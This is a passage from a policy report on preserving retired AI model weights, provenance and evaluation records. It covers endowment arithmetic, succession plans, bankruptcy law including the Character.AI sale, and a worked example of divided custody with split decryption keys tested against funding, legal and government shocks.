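Storage is only a tenth of this total. The cost of test runs could rise or fall, because future chips will probably run an old model more cheaply, but an engineer may need weeks to make its inference code work on them. Legal costs are the least predictable, since fighting one subpoena could use up many years' budget.

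Secrecy makes custody much more expensive. Two full-time vetted employees at $150,000 each would cost $300,000 a year, not counting guards or isolated computers.

Much of the spending also comes at the start. *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2012) notes that in some studies, half the total cost of preservation came from taking material into the archive. For a model, that would include negotiating the agreement, describing the files and getting the first test run to work. The $20,000 budget leaves those costs out, so the depositor should pay them separately.

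### How large an endowment has to be

An endowment is a sum that a custodian invests to pay its costs from the returns. An endowment E that earns a real return r, after inflation and investment fees, produces E × r a year without shrinking in value. It can cover a yearly cost C forever if E × r = C, so the custodian needs E = C/r. A cost of $20,000 a year therefore requires about $670,000 at a real return of 3%, or $2 million at 1%.

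A fixed term costs less because the custodian can spend the capital as well. For n years, the fund needs C × (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>)/r.

| Real return | Endowment for $20,000 a year, for ever | Endowment for $20,000 a year, for fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000,000 | $784,000 |
| 2% | $1,000,000 | $628,000 |
| 3% | $667,000 | $515,000 |
| 4% | $500,000 | $430,000 |

When investment returns are low, keeping files forever costs far more than keeping them for fifty years. A depositor that can't afford $2 million could pay for fifty years and let a later generation decide whether to continue.

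The formula assumes a steady return, which no real fund earns. If a market crash wipes out 30% of the $667,000 in the first year and the custodian keeps spending $20,000 a year, the fund will be empty after about 41 years, even if it earns 3% every year after the crash. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore reject calculations based on one constant rate and simulate many possible histories of interest rates. A simple safeguard is to cap yearly spending at a fixed share of the fund's current value, although the custodian must then cut its work after a crash.

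### When storage prices stop falling

For about thirty years, the price of storing a byte on disk fell by 30% to 40% a year. Falling prices reduce the endowment needed to pay for storage indefinitely. If storage initially costs C a year and the endowment earns a real return of r, the endowment needed is C/r when costs stay constant and C/(r + d) when they fall by a share d each year. At a real return of 3%, storage that initially costs $2,000 a year needs an endowment of about $6,000 if prices fall by 30% a year, $15,000 if they fall by 10%, and $67,000 if they do not fall.

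Some archives set their fees as if disk prices would keep falling. In 2010 Princeton University described a service that would keep data forever at twice the initial cost. Rosenthal (2014), in *Talk at FAST BoF*, points out that it charged $3,000 a terabyte when shops sold disks for $50 a terabyte, so the university was either paying far too much for disks or doubted its own formula. In his model, the endowment needed to keep three disk copies was about $1,000 a terabyte if prices kept falling at the old rate. The endowment rose steeply when the yearly price fall was below 20%, and had doubled by the time the fall slowed to 10%.

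The fall in storage prices has since slowed. Rosenthal's notes on the 2026 meeting put disk density growth at about 11% a year since around 2010, and describe hard drive prices as "skyrocketing" because of demand from AI. 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage Is Making It More Expensive and Harder* reports that Western Digital, one of the largest manufacturers, had essentially sold out of its 2026 stock to business customers. The Open Planets Foundation's *Archival Institutions and the Endowment Model* criticises the many endowment plans that assume prices will fall forever.

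Disk prices can also rise suddenly. They almost doubled after floods in Thailand in 2011 destroyed about 40% of the world's disk-making capacity. In simulations by Rosenthal and colleagues, a one-year doubling hardly affected the endowment when prices were otherwise falling fast, but it had a large effect when they were falling slowly, especially if it came just as the archive had to replace its disks.

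The same simulations support adding a margin to the endowment. With prices falling by 25% a year, raising the endowment by only about 10% increased its chance of lasting a century from almost zero to near certainty. The model was a prototype that the researchers had not checked against real archives, so its exact sums deserve less weight than the pattern.

Rosenthal was concerned with archives that store enormous amounts of data. When only a few models are stored, wages are a bigger risk than storage prices. If storage prices never fell again, the endowment for storage would have to be $67,000, which is $61,000 more than in the optimistic case. If the engineer's pay rose by 1% a year more than inflation, the endowment needed to cover $12,000 a year for staff would rise from $400,000 to $600,000 at a 3% return. A depositor reviewing an endowment plan should check its assumption about wages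 first.

### What makes each source of money stop

Members' dues, deposit fees, a legally required levy on developers, or a government budget can also fund an archive, and each of these sources stops for a different reason.

| Source | What makes it stop | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | Poor returns, overspending, or a board that uses the money for something else | A restricted fund with a spending cap |
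| Annual dues | Members leave or cut their budgets | A reserve large enough to pay for an orderly closure |
| One-off deposit fee | The fee was too low, or the archive spent it on other files | Putting the whole fee into a restricted endowment |
| Levy on developers | Lawmakers repeal or divert it, or the developers shrink | A fund outside the general treasury |
| State budget | A yearly vote, or a new government's priorities | Funding for several years, with a copy elsewhere |

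Most of the people who pay an archive's dues will not benefit from it. In their *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture* (2025), the founders of LOCKSS recall that librarians were reluctant to spend scarce money on future readers. Their programme survived fluctuating income by keeping a very small staff, paying modest salaries and building up reserves. At CLOCKSS, publishers provide 70% of the income and libraries 30%, and the gap is widening. An AI archive that depended as heavily on developers would have trouble refusing their requests.

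Larger institutions also give preservation low priority in their yearly budgets. Educopia Institute's *Sustaining Collaboration among Community-Supported Digital Preservation Services and planning for Continued Impact* reports that only about 27% of survey respondents worked at institutions that treated digital preservation as important and whose leaders agreed on it. Rosenthal and colleagues note that many university libraries can't carry reserves from one year to the next. A university that offers to keep a model for fifty years may therefore have no lawful way to save for the later years.

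A one-off fee is risky if the archive treats it as ordinary income. Suppose an archive charges $100,000 per model and spends the money within five years. It then needs fees from new models to pay for keeping the old ones, and fails when developers stop depositing.

Levies could raise enough money with little effect on developers. At 0.01% of revenue, a developer with annual revenue of $500 million would pay $50,000 a year, two and a half times the budget above. But a legislature would have to pass the levy and then keep it unchanged for decades.

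Public funding can end even for well-known material. The US National Institutes of Health ran *Environmental Health Perspectives*, a journal more than fifty years old. The journal stopped taking submissions in April 2025 because of funding constraints, and its website went offline in December after its maintenance contracts expired. In a comment on the lecture's page, Rosenthal cites a report that nothing appeared to be lost, because libraries held copies in the LOCKSS network.

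A limited endowment is best used to cover the minimum needed to preserve the files. If storage, hash checks and a basic audit cost $8,000 a year, about $267,000 would pay for them permanently at 3%. Dues or grants could then pay for test runs and researchers' access. When that funding ran out, the archive would offer a poorer service but would not lose the files.

### What a succession plan should contain

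A succession plan sets out who will take over the files, money and duties if the custodian closes. Strecker and colleagues found that 44% of the closed research repositories they counted had named another repository that took over their data. A binding plan needs five clauses.

The early-warning clause should list events that outsiders can check, such as reserves below one year's costs plus the cost of closing, a missed hash check, accounts more than six months late, or the loss of a funder that provides a quarter of the income. The custodian should have to tell the depositor and the successor within 30 days of any of these events. MetaArchive's rule on its reserve worked this way.

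Such a sign, rather than bankruptcy, should also trigger the handover. American law generally overrides a clause that ends a contract because one side has filed for bankruptcy. A filing also stops others from taking property out of the company without the court's permission, which a successor might then need to collect the files.

The handover plan must name a successor that has signed an agreement to take over. The successor should have a different main funder from the current custodian and preferably be in a different country. Because the successor may also fail, the plan should name a reserve and require both institutions to confirm their acceptance every three years. The simplest protection is to give the successor an encrypted copy at the start, so that the handover mainly involves transferring keys, money and duties.

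Money for the transfer has to be separate from the custodian's other funds, because storage companies charge far more for taking data out than for putting them in. Rosenthal calculates that retrieving an archive costs as much as 20 months of storage at Microsoft, 50 at Amazon and 176 at Google. Rosenthal and colleagues warn that a customer might be able to afford storage but not access to its own files. Retrieving one set of ten snapshots would cost between $800 and $4,200. Adding three months of an engineer's time and $10,000 for lawyers, the successor would need about $44,000. The successor or a trust should hold this money, since the custodian's creditors could claim it from the custodian's own account.

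The successor also needs every right the custodian had: to copy the files, convert them, run the model, admit researchers and pass everything on again. American courts generally do not let the holder of a non-exclusive copyright licence transfer it without the owner's consent, so the developer should give that consent in the original agreement. Confidentiality duties, export licences and the arrangements for key shares must also pass to the successor. The chemistry journal *Heterocycles* shows the value of settling rights early. After it ceased publication in 2023, it disappeared from its publisher's website, and even subscribers lost access. In June 2024 the universities of Edinburgh and Stanford, which already held the files through CLOCKSS, made all 106 volumes free to read.

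The two institutions should rehearse the handover every three to five years. The successor should receive one snapshot, decrypt it, compare the hashes, run the model and reproduce a set of saved answers, using only the documents in the deposit. Sending all ten snapshots over an ordinary one-gigabit connection takes about two days, so if a rehearsal takes three months, the cause is probably a missing document, password or permission. The successor can also use the cost of the rehearsal to correct the transfer budget.

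### Character.AI's bankruptcy sale

Character.AI, which ran a service for talking to AI characters, had no such plan for its models and records. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set out a plan to sell or license all or substantially all of its assets "free and clear", meaning a buyer would not inherit most of the company's old debts or the claims against it.

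In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired Character.ai and its users' data. The standard sale contract filed on 5 November contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder, whose offer sets the minimum price at an auction. It offered $10 million in cash and would collect a $350,000 fee if someone else won (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Character.AI's promises in the signed contract about users' consent and privacy expired when the sale closed. The contract also called for a court order letting the chats move without further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on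 moving chats without further consent*).

Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The sale included private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Some users had discussed self-harm with "therapist" characters. The company's privacy policy had told them, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The states complained that the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data, according to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026). They asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data.

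Character.AI had also tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge approved the opening bid only after requiring the company to identify the backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.ai's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), gives the main terms. The sale was still pending on 5 December. The court had scheduled its hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expected to close the sale around the end of the month.

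| Asset | Where it goes under the announced terms |
|---|---|
| App, website, brand and AI models | Smirks and Pangs |
| Adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories | Smirks and Pangs |
| Accounts of under-18s and their data | Not to Smirks and Pangs; no other destination announced |
| Certain intellectual property | Disney gets a permanent, non-exclusive licence, as part of a $20 million deal that also covers some legal claims |
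| Evaluation records and training-data provenance | Not mentioned |

The states got part of what they wanted. The sale excludes the children's data but includes adults' sensitive chats. Character.AI says it is not selling to a data buyer, since the new owner will run the service and users need their histories. That is a fair reason to transfer the chats, but it does not limit what the new owner may do with them later.

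For a custodian, the gaps are just as serious. The statement mentions no duty to keep old versions of the models or the tests that Character.AI ran on them. Excluding the children's data protects their privacy, but it also leaves unclear who, once the bankrupt company has sold its business, will look after records that could matter in lawsuits over harm to children.

A bankruptcy sale can include limits on how the buyer uses what it buys. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025) reports that when the genetic-testing company failed in 2025, its co-founder Anne Wojcicki and a non-profit research institute won its customers' DNA data with an offer of $305 million and accepted new limits on the data's use. Those customers benefited because the bidder was willing to accept limits, but a depositor can't count on finding such a bidder.

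### Weights and records as assets for creditors

When an American company files for bankruptcy, nearly everything it owns becomes part of an estate. A trustee, or the company's managers under court supervision, runs the estate and has to seek the best value for creditors. This affects model weights, training-data provenance and evaluation records very differently.

Weights may be worth a lot, especially if they are secret, so the estate has a reason to sell them and to oppose giving copies to researchers. A buyer might want only the newest model and delete the rest. A promise like Anthropic's to preserve old weights would not normally bind that buyer.

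Evaluation records have little sale value, cost money to keep and may help people who are suing the company. The law lets a bankruptcy trustee abandon property that is a burden to the estate or worth very little to it. If the records are in a rented cloud account, the storage company may delete them once nobody pays the bill. A court can order the estate to keep evidence for a lawsuit, but somebody has to ask in time. The bankruptcy clause in Article 18 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems.

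Provenance records can be valuable to a buyer, who needs to know which data licences come with the model. If the records contain personal information, American bankruptcy law restricts a sale that would break the company's privacy policy. It generally requires an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court, but the judge may still approve the sale.

### What an earlier deposit can protect

A developer can keep a copy out of its bankruptcy estate by depositing it while the business is healthy. If a trustee holds that copy separately for a charitable purpose, the developer's creditors normally have no claim to it. A contract with an archive can also work if the developer gives the archive ownership of the drives and a permanent, fully paid licence to the files. A bankrupt company may stop performing a licence agreement, but American law generally lets the licensee keep rights it already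 has in copyrighted works and trade secrets.

A promise of future payments protects the archive much less than a lump sum paid at deposit. If the developer agreed to pay $20,000 a year for fifty years and then went bankrupt, the archive would join the other unsecured creditors, who might receive ten cents on the dollar or nothing.

Federal law allows gifts made during insolvency to be undone if they were made within two years before the bankruptcy filing. State laws often extend this to four years. A deposited copy is easier to defend than a gift of cash, because the developer still has its own copy to sell. Creditors could argue that a secret model is worth less once a second institution holds it. Strict access rules for the first few years would weaken that argument.

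Even after a deposit, a buyer can acquire, run or delete the developer's own copy. The deposit also protects only what has reached the custodian. A developer that deposits once a year could fail with eleven months of tests still on its own servers. The agreement should therefore require the developer to send each model's weights, hashes and evaluation records at release, and new test results every month after that.

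## Dividing custody among several institutions

No kind of custodian is strong on everything a depositor needs. The table rates each kind for each asset on survival, fidelity to the deposit's purpose, and accountability. The ratings are rough judgments based on the cases and survival figures above, and a particular institution may do better or worse than the rating for its kind.

| Custodian and asset | Survival | Fidelity to purpose | Accountability |
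|---|---|---|---|
| State: weights | Good: it can guard them, and another agency usually takes over if one closes | Poor: it may want to use the model itself | Poor: secrecy law can hide what happens to them |
| State: provenance | Fair: officials may not select it for permanent keeping | Fair: a regulator loses interest once it can no longer enforce a rule | Fair: information laws apply, but exempt trade secrets |
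| State: evaluation record | Fair: officials may not select the test files | Poor: the state may have used the model and be a defendant | Fair: courts can order a search if someone knows what to ask for |
| Trust: weights | Fair: it can last for centuries, but neglected files stop working | Good: courts hold trustees to a clear purpose while the money lasts | Fair: outsiders can sue only if the deed gives them rights |
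| Trust: provenance | Good: documents cost little to keep | Good: trustees gain nothing from gaps in it | Fair: people whose data it lists generally can't sue |
| Trust: evaluation record | Good: it is mostly text | Fair: a trustee that the developer pays each year may turn claimants away | Fair: enforcement falls mainly to one public official |
| Cooperative: weights | Poor: members leave when they stop using the archive | Fair: members may sell or restrict access | Fair: members can remove directors, but nobody else can |
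| Cooperative: provenance | Poor: few members need it | Poor: developers may prefer it incomplete | Poor: people whose data it lists have no vote |
| Cooperative: evaluation record | Fair: insurers need it and can pay | Poor: members may agree to keep awkward tests closed | Poor: injured users have no vote |
| Archive: weights | Fair: storage is easy, but running old models takes rare skills | Fair: its habits of openness and copying conflict with secrecy | Fair: the depositor can sue, but may no longer exist |
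| Archive: provenance | Good: other archives can easily hold copies | Good: preservation is its main work | Fair: a public catalogue shows gaps, but few people can sue over them |
| Archive: evaluation record | Good: other archives can easily hold copies | Good: it has no stake in the results | Fair: a researcher it turns away usually can't sue |

A depositor with only documents can probably rely on two or three independent archives. Weights are harder to place because a state holding them might use them, trustees usually have no storage, and most archives could not keep out a foreign intelligence service. Several institutions can divide the work, each doing the part it is good at.

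### Seeds and nuclear fuel

Two international stores already work this way. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Arctic Norway keeps duplicate seeds from gene banks around the world. Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* explains that Norway owns the vault and manages it with the Crop Trust and NordGen, a regional gene bank. The seeds still belong to the gene banks that sent them, and the vault's staff do not open the boxes, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Purpose, operations and organisation*. FAO, the UN's food agency, notes that Norway reports on the vault every two years to the governing body of the international treaty on plant genetic resources. A research centre made the first withdrawal in 2015, after losing the use of its gene bank near Aleppo in the Syrian war.

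Only the institution that deposited a box can take it out. That rule would not suit an AI model, because a bankrupt developer could not ask for its files back. A trust should therefore be the depositor.

The other store holds low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, for countries that can't buy reactor fuel elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns and controls the uranium, and Kazakhstan operates the store under its own safety law. The agency's board set the conditions for release in 2010, nine years before any fuel arrived. They include a disrupted supply and no other way to obtain fuel, according to the Arms Control Association (2015). Donors pledged $150 million to cover costs until 2036, according to the IAEA's *Fully stocked and operational*.

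Both stores separate ownership from physical possession, and both set the rules for withdrawal in advance. Neither is twenty years old yet, so they are evidence that this division can work, but not that it can last fifty years.

### An example: a model retired in 2027

In a hypothetical example, a developer releases a model in early 2026 and retires it in mid-2027. That lifespan is typical. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) reports Siddiqui's count of 22 retirements at three providers, with a median time from release to retirement of 16.4 months. The developer gives ten snapshots of the model, 20 terabytes in all, to a trust that will keep them until 2077.

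| Role | Who has it | What they can do | What they cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A charitable trust in England, with three universities entitled to enforce its deed | Hold title and the endowment, and decide who may use the model | Decrypt the weights |
| Storage | Independent archives in Canada, Switzerland and Japan | Keep one encrypted copy each and check its hashes | Decrypt the weights |
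| Key holders | A university library, a scientific academy, an insurers' cooperative, a consumer organisation and a standards laboratory, in five other countries | Decrypt a copy, if any three agree | Obtain a copy |
| Inspector | The British government, under a statute | Examine the trust's books and attend hash checks and test runs | Decrypt or remove the weights |

Anyone who wants to use the model needs a written decision from the trust, a copy from an archive and three key shares. Researchers work in an isolated room at one of the archives and leave with their results but not the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) similarly requires each isolated network with access to a sensitive model's weights to be in one building, without a direct link to any other, and requires large transfers to travel on encrypted drives.

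A British statute does not bind an archive in Japan, so the storage contracts have to require the archives to admit the inspectors. The archives publish the evaluation record and the provenance documents, except for hazardous or private passages, which they encrypt along with the weights.

Basic care costs an assumed $60,000 a year: $30,000 for the archives (including a test run every three years); $20,000 for the trustee and an auditor; and $10,000 for the key holders. At a real return of 3%, an endowment of $1.54 million pays for this until 2077. Six outside funders each give another $10,000 a year for researchers' access.

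### What happens as key holders fail

Suppose each key holder has a half-life of ten years, its share disappears when it closes, and nobody replaces it. After thirty years each holder has a 1 in 8 chance of still existing. The chance that at least three of the five remain is 10 × (1/8)<sup>3</sup> × (7/8)<sup>2</sup> + 5 × (1/8)<sup>4</sup> × (7/8) + (1/8)<sup>5</sup>, or about 1.6%. If fewer than three key holders remain, nobody can read the three copies, even if all of them are in perfect condition.

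| Years without replacement | Chance that at least three of five holders remain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 30 | 1.6% |

The remaining holders must therefore issue new shares quickly whenever a holder fails. If they replace failed holders only at the end of each year, the chance that three fail in the same year is 0.27%, which adds up to 7.8% over thirty years and 12.7% over fifty. If they replace them every quarter, the risk falls to 0.6% over thirty years and 1% over fifty. In the example, the Swiss archive requires every holder to show each quarter that it still has its share. The expected number of replacements over fifty years is about 17 for key holders and about ten for archives.

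IANA manages the master signing key for the internet's domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. It keeps an encrypted backup of the key, and recovering it takes five of the seven shares held by volunteers, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022). IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* shows that only three of the seven volunteers appointed in 2010 still serve. One left in 2017, one in 2021 and two in 2024, so without replacements the backup would have become unreadable in 2024. Losing four of seven in about 16 years implies a half-life of roughly 13 years, though seven people are a very small sample.

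The system has survived because IANA prepares for departures. Each holder proves once a year that they still have their share and should name an emergency contact. A new holder can take over a departing holder's share if it is returned in packaging that shows no sign of tampering. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* describes a pool of approved substitutes, which currently has 12 members. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) records that staff replaced two holders and reissued the shares in April 2024, during a ceremony that IANA broadcast live. One weakness is that no contract requires the volunteers to do their duties, so the key holders in the example should sign one.

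The number of shares needed to decrypt the records also matters. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members include many of the world's experts on encryption, held an election in which three trustees each had part of the key to the results. Decryption required all three parts, and one trustee lost his (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that nobody could recover the result (statement reproduced in Gutmann, 2025, *When your security is too secure*). It ran the election again and let any two of the three trustees decrypt the votes.

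### Year 5: the weights prove dangerous

In 2032 a visiting researcher finds that the model is far better at planning biological attacks than its original tests showed, and tells the trust, the archive and the key holders. The trust can immediately freeze all access by withdrawing its permission. If it hesitates, any three of the five key holders can do the same by withholding their shares, since the other two cannot decrypt a copy. After two teams have confirmed the finding, an independent panel decides whether to seal or destroy the weights.

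If the panel seals them, the trust should have one copy destroyed and move the other two to guarded sites. A university archive should not hold such a file. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to develop. A government could guard the encrypted copies without being able to read them, much as Norway guards seeds in closed boxes.

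The danger Haggstrom describes would remain if the developer kept its own copy, because the trust has no power over that copy. The deposit agreement should therefore require the developer to follow the panel's decision too. If the panel orders destruction, researchers lose the chance to learn how the model acquired its ability, except from what they record beforehand.

### Year 8: the developer goes bankrupt

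The developer's bankruptcy filing in 2035 is public, and the trust has to act within days. It should show the court that it owns the deposited copies, since the bankruptcy estate takes in "virtually all legal or equitable interests" of the debtor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI Ownership, Licensing, and Asset Values* (2026). The 2027 gift is by now too old for creditors to undo, and the trust already has its endowment. When Anthropic promised to keep its weights, Mowshowitz recommended this kind of planning in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, where he called it practical to commit to having others take over if the company ended.

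Anything the developer never deposited, such as internal messages about the tests, could still be lost. Buyers may compete for that material. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* points out that engineers' discussions and human feedback from a company's own model evaluations can be extremely valuable for training new models. A buyer might therefore keep them private.

Ownership can also be less clear than the deposit agreement suggests. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues note that many companies adapt a closed model licensed from another company, and so have only limited rights in the result. If the retired model was one of these, the trust needed the licensor's consent in 2027, and that consent will be much harder to get in 2035.

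### Year 15: a government demands sole possession

In 2042 the British government could order the trustees to hand over every copy and bar them from discussing the order. It might have a good reason, such as evidence that a hostile state is trying to steal the weights. The trustees must obey British law, so the arrangement cannot depend on their refusing.

If the trust asks for all three copies at once, the archives' contracts require them to tell the universities and wait 90 days. Under the deed, a reserve trustee abroad also takes over the power to instruct the archives if the English trustees come under compulsion. Some offshore trusts have such a provision, known as a Cuba clause. A British court might not recognise the transfer, but the government would then need Canadian, Swiss or Japanese courts to enforce its order.

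The uranium store has a stronger defence because international law protects its owner, the IAEA. Kazakhstan is a party to the agreement on the IAEA's privileges and immunities, according to the host agreement (available on zakonpravo.kz). A private trust has no such immunity. It is protected because no government has both a copy and three key holders within its reach.

That protection depends on the holders' political independence as well as on the technology. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which considers a split key for a Chinese system of identifying AI agents, notes that if the state appointed all the holders, their independence would be "institutional, not mathematical". A powerful government could likewise push its allies to pressure three of the five holders. Even if every holder resisted, researchers might lose access for years and the trust might lose any money it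 kept in Britain.

### Year 20: half the funders leave

Three of the six outside funders withdraw in 2047, which cuts yearly income for researcher access from $60,000 to $30,000. The trust notices first because it collects the money, and its contracts require it to tell the archives within 30 days. It then admits fewer researchers. The endowment still pays for storage, hash checks, key holders and test runs.

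The less obvious risk is losing skilled staff. The engineers who help visiting researchers also keep the inference code working, and an archive with half as many visits may no longer employ them. The trust should move the next test run earlier, while those engineers are still there to explain what they do. If an archive also depends on one of the departing funders, the trust should start replacing that archive immediately instead of waiting to see whether it survives.

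### Year 30: the trustees stop publishing accounts

By 2057 the original trustees are dead or retired, and their successors miss the deadline for the yearly accounts. The three universities take turns checking the accounts, and the one whose turn it is writes to the trustees. If it receives nothing within 60 days, it asks the Charity Commission or a court to investigate and, if necessary, replace the trustees. Meanwhile, the key holders refuse all requests to open the files.

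If the trustees go silent, the archives can carry on because the trust pays them two years in advance. They also regularly publish proofs that they still have the files, as *Proof of Retention* proposes for developers, so outsiders can still see that the copies exist. The Swiss archive continues its roll call of key holders. If the trustees were responsible for the roll call and neglected it for five years, there would be a 15% chance that too few key holders remained.

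A court can remove trustees but may be unable to recover money they have lost. If the trustees spent most of the endowment before anyone noticed, the universities would have to find new funds within two years or keep fewer copies.

### One well-funded custodian instead

A depositor could avoid most of these arrangements by giving everything to one strong institution. The earlier budget for looking after ten snapshots was $20,000 a year, which requires an endowment of $515,000 to last fifty years at 3%. Dividing custody triples the endowment to $1.54 million. With that amount, a single custodian could employ a half-time engineer to keep the model running, and its staff would not have to arrange 27 replacements of other institutions.

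The simplest arrangement is for a developer to keep its own models. Anthropic calls its promise to do so "a small and low-cost first step".

One endowed custodian outside the developer would handle three of the five shocks about as well as several institutions would. It could seal a dangerous model faster, its copy would be unaffected by a developer's bankruptcy, and it would not need outside funders for basic care. It would do much worse in years 15 and 30, because a government could seize everything with one order, and no other institution would have a copy if the custodian's board stopped reporting. Even with a half-life of fifty years, it would have only a 50% chance of lasting until 2077.

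Dividing custody is therefore worth its cost mainly for secret weights that a government might want, or records that a custodian might wish to hide. It adds little for published weights, since anyone can keep a copy. A cheaper compromise is for one custodian to do the work while a named successor in another country holds an encrypted copy from the start.

### When everyone is responsible

The more serious objection is that people take less care when others share their duty. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure, because one traitor can defeat a whole team, each guard may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. A simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of these three reasons. In the formal model in *Redundancy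 and Reliability*, free-riding can likewise make a system with more backups less reliable.

Bunn (2004) pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the size of the effect depends on how each added guard is assumed to reduce the others' effectiveness. Sagan's illustration starts with one guard who is 75% effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Applied to institutions that might notice a missing file, this gives two institutions an 84% chance of noticing, five a 56% chance and six no chance. If each addition instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, five institutions have a 92% chance. If the reduction is 5% of the current level, they have a 99% chance. Bunn found no public data to show which assumption is right, and recommended measuring the effect in exercises.

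Custodians can run such exercises cheaply. An auditor could secretly arrange for one key holder to miss a roll call, or for an archive to leave a snapshot off its yearly list, then time how long the others take to object.

The objection is strongest when nobody has written down who does what. Wetmore (2007) found that people had divided responsibility for New Orleans's flood defences among the various parts in an "unsystematic and often unspoken way". In the example, each archive is responsible for its own copy, one archive calls the roll and one university checks each year's accounts. Likewise, the uranium store's operator has prime responsibility for security, even though the IAEA owns the fuel.

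Some of the problem remains, because if three key holders failed in one quarter, every institution could show it had done its own job and the weights would still be unreadable. The contracts should therefore make the trust answerable to outsiders for the whole arrangement, whichever institution was at fault, and let the trust claim against the others afterwards.

### A checklist for real proposals

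A depositor can put these questions to anyone who offers to keep a model, and should ask for the documents behind each answer.

1. Who owns the files, and who must answer to outsiders if they disappear?
2. Could one government, funder or supplier destroy every copy, or obtain both a copy and enough key shares to open it?
3. If a copy, a key share or a whole institution vanished tomorrow, who would notice first, and how soon?
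4. Have replacements for each institution already signed an agreement, and does someone other than the trustees start the process?
5. When did people who had not built the model last run it using only the deposited files?
6. Is the money for basic care already in a restricted fund, and what stops first if half the other income goes?
7. Who may freeze, open or destroy the weights, and on what evidence?
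8. Which outsiders can go to court, and who pays their costs?
9. What does the proposal protect against that one custodian with a good successor would not, and is that worth the extra cost?
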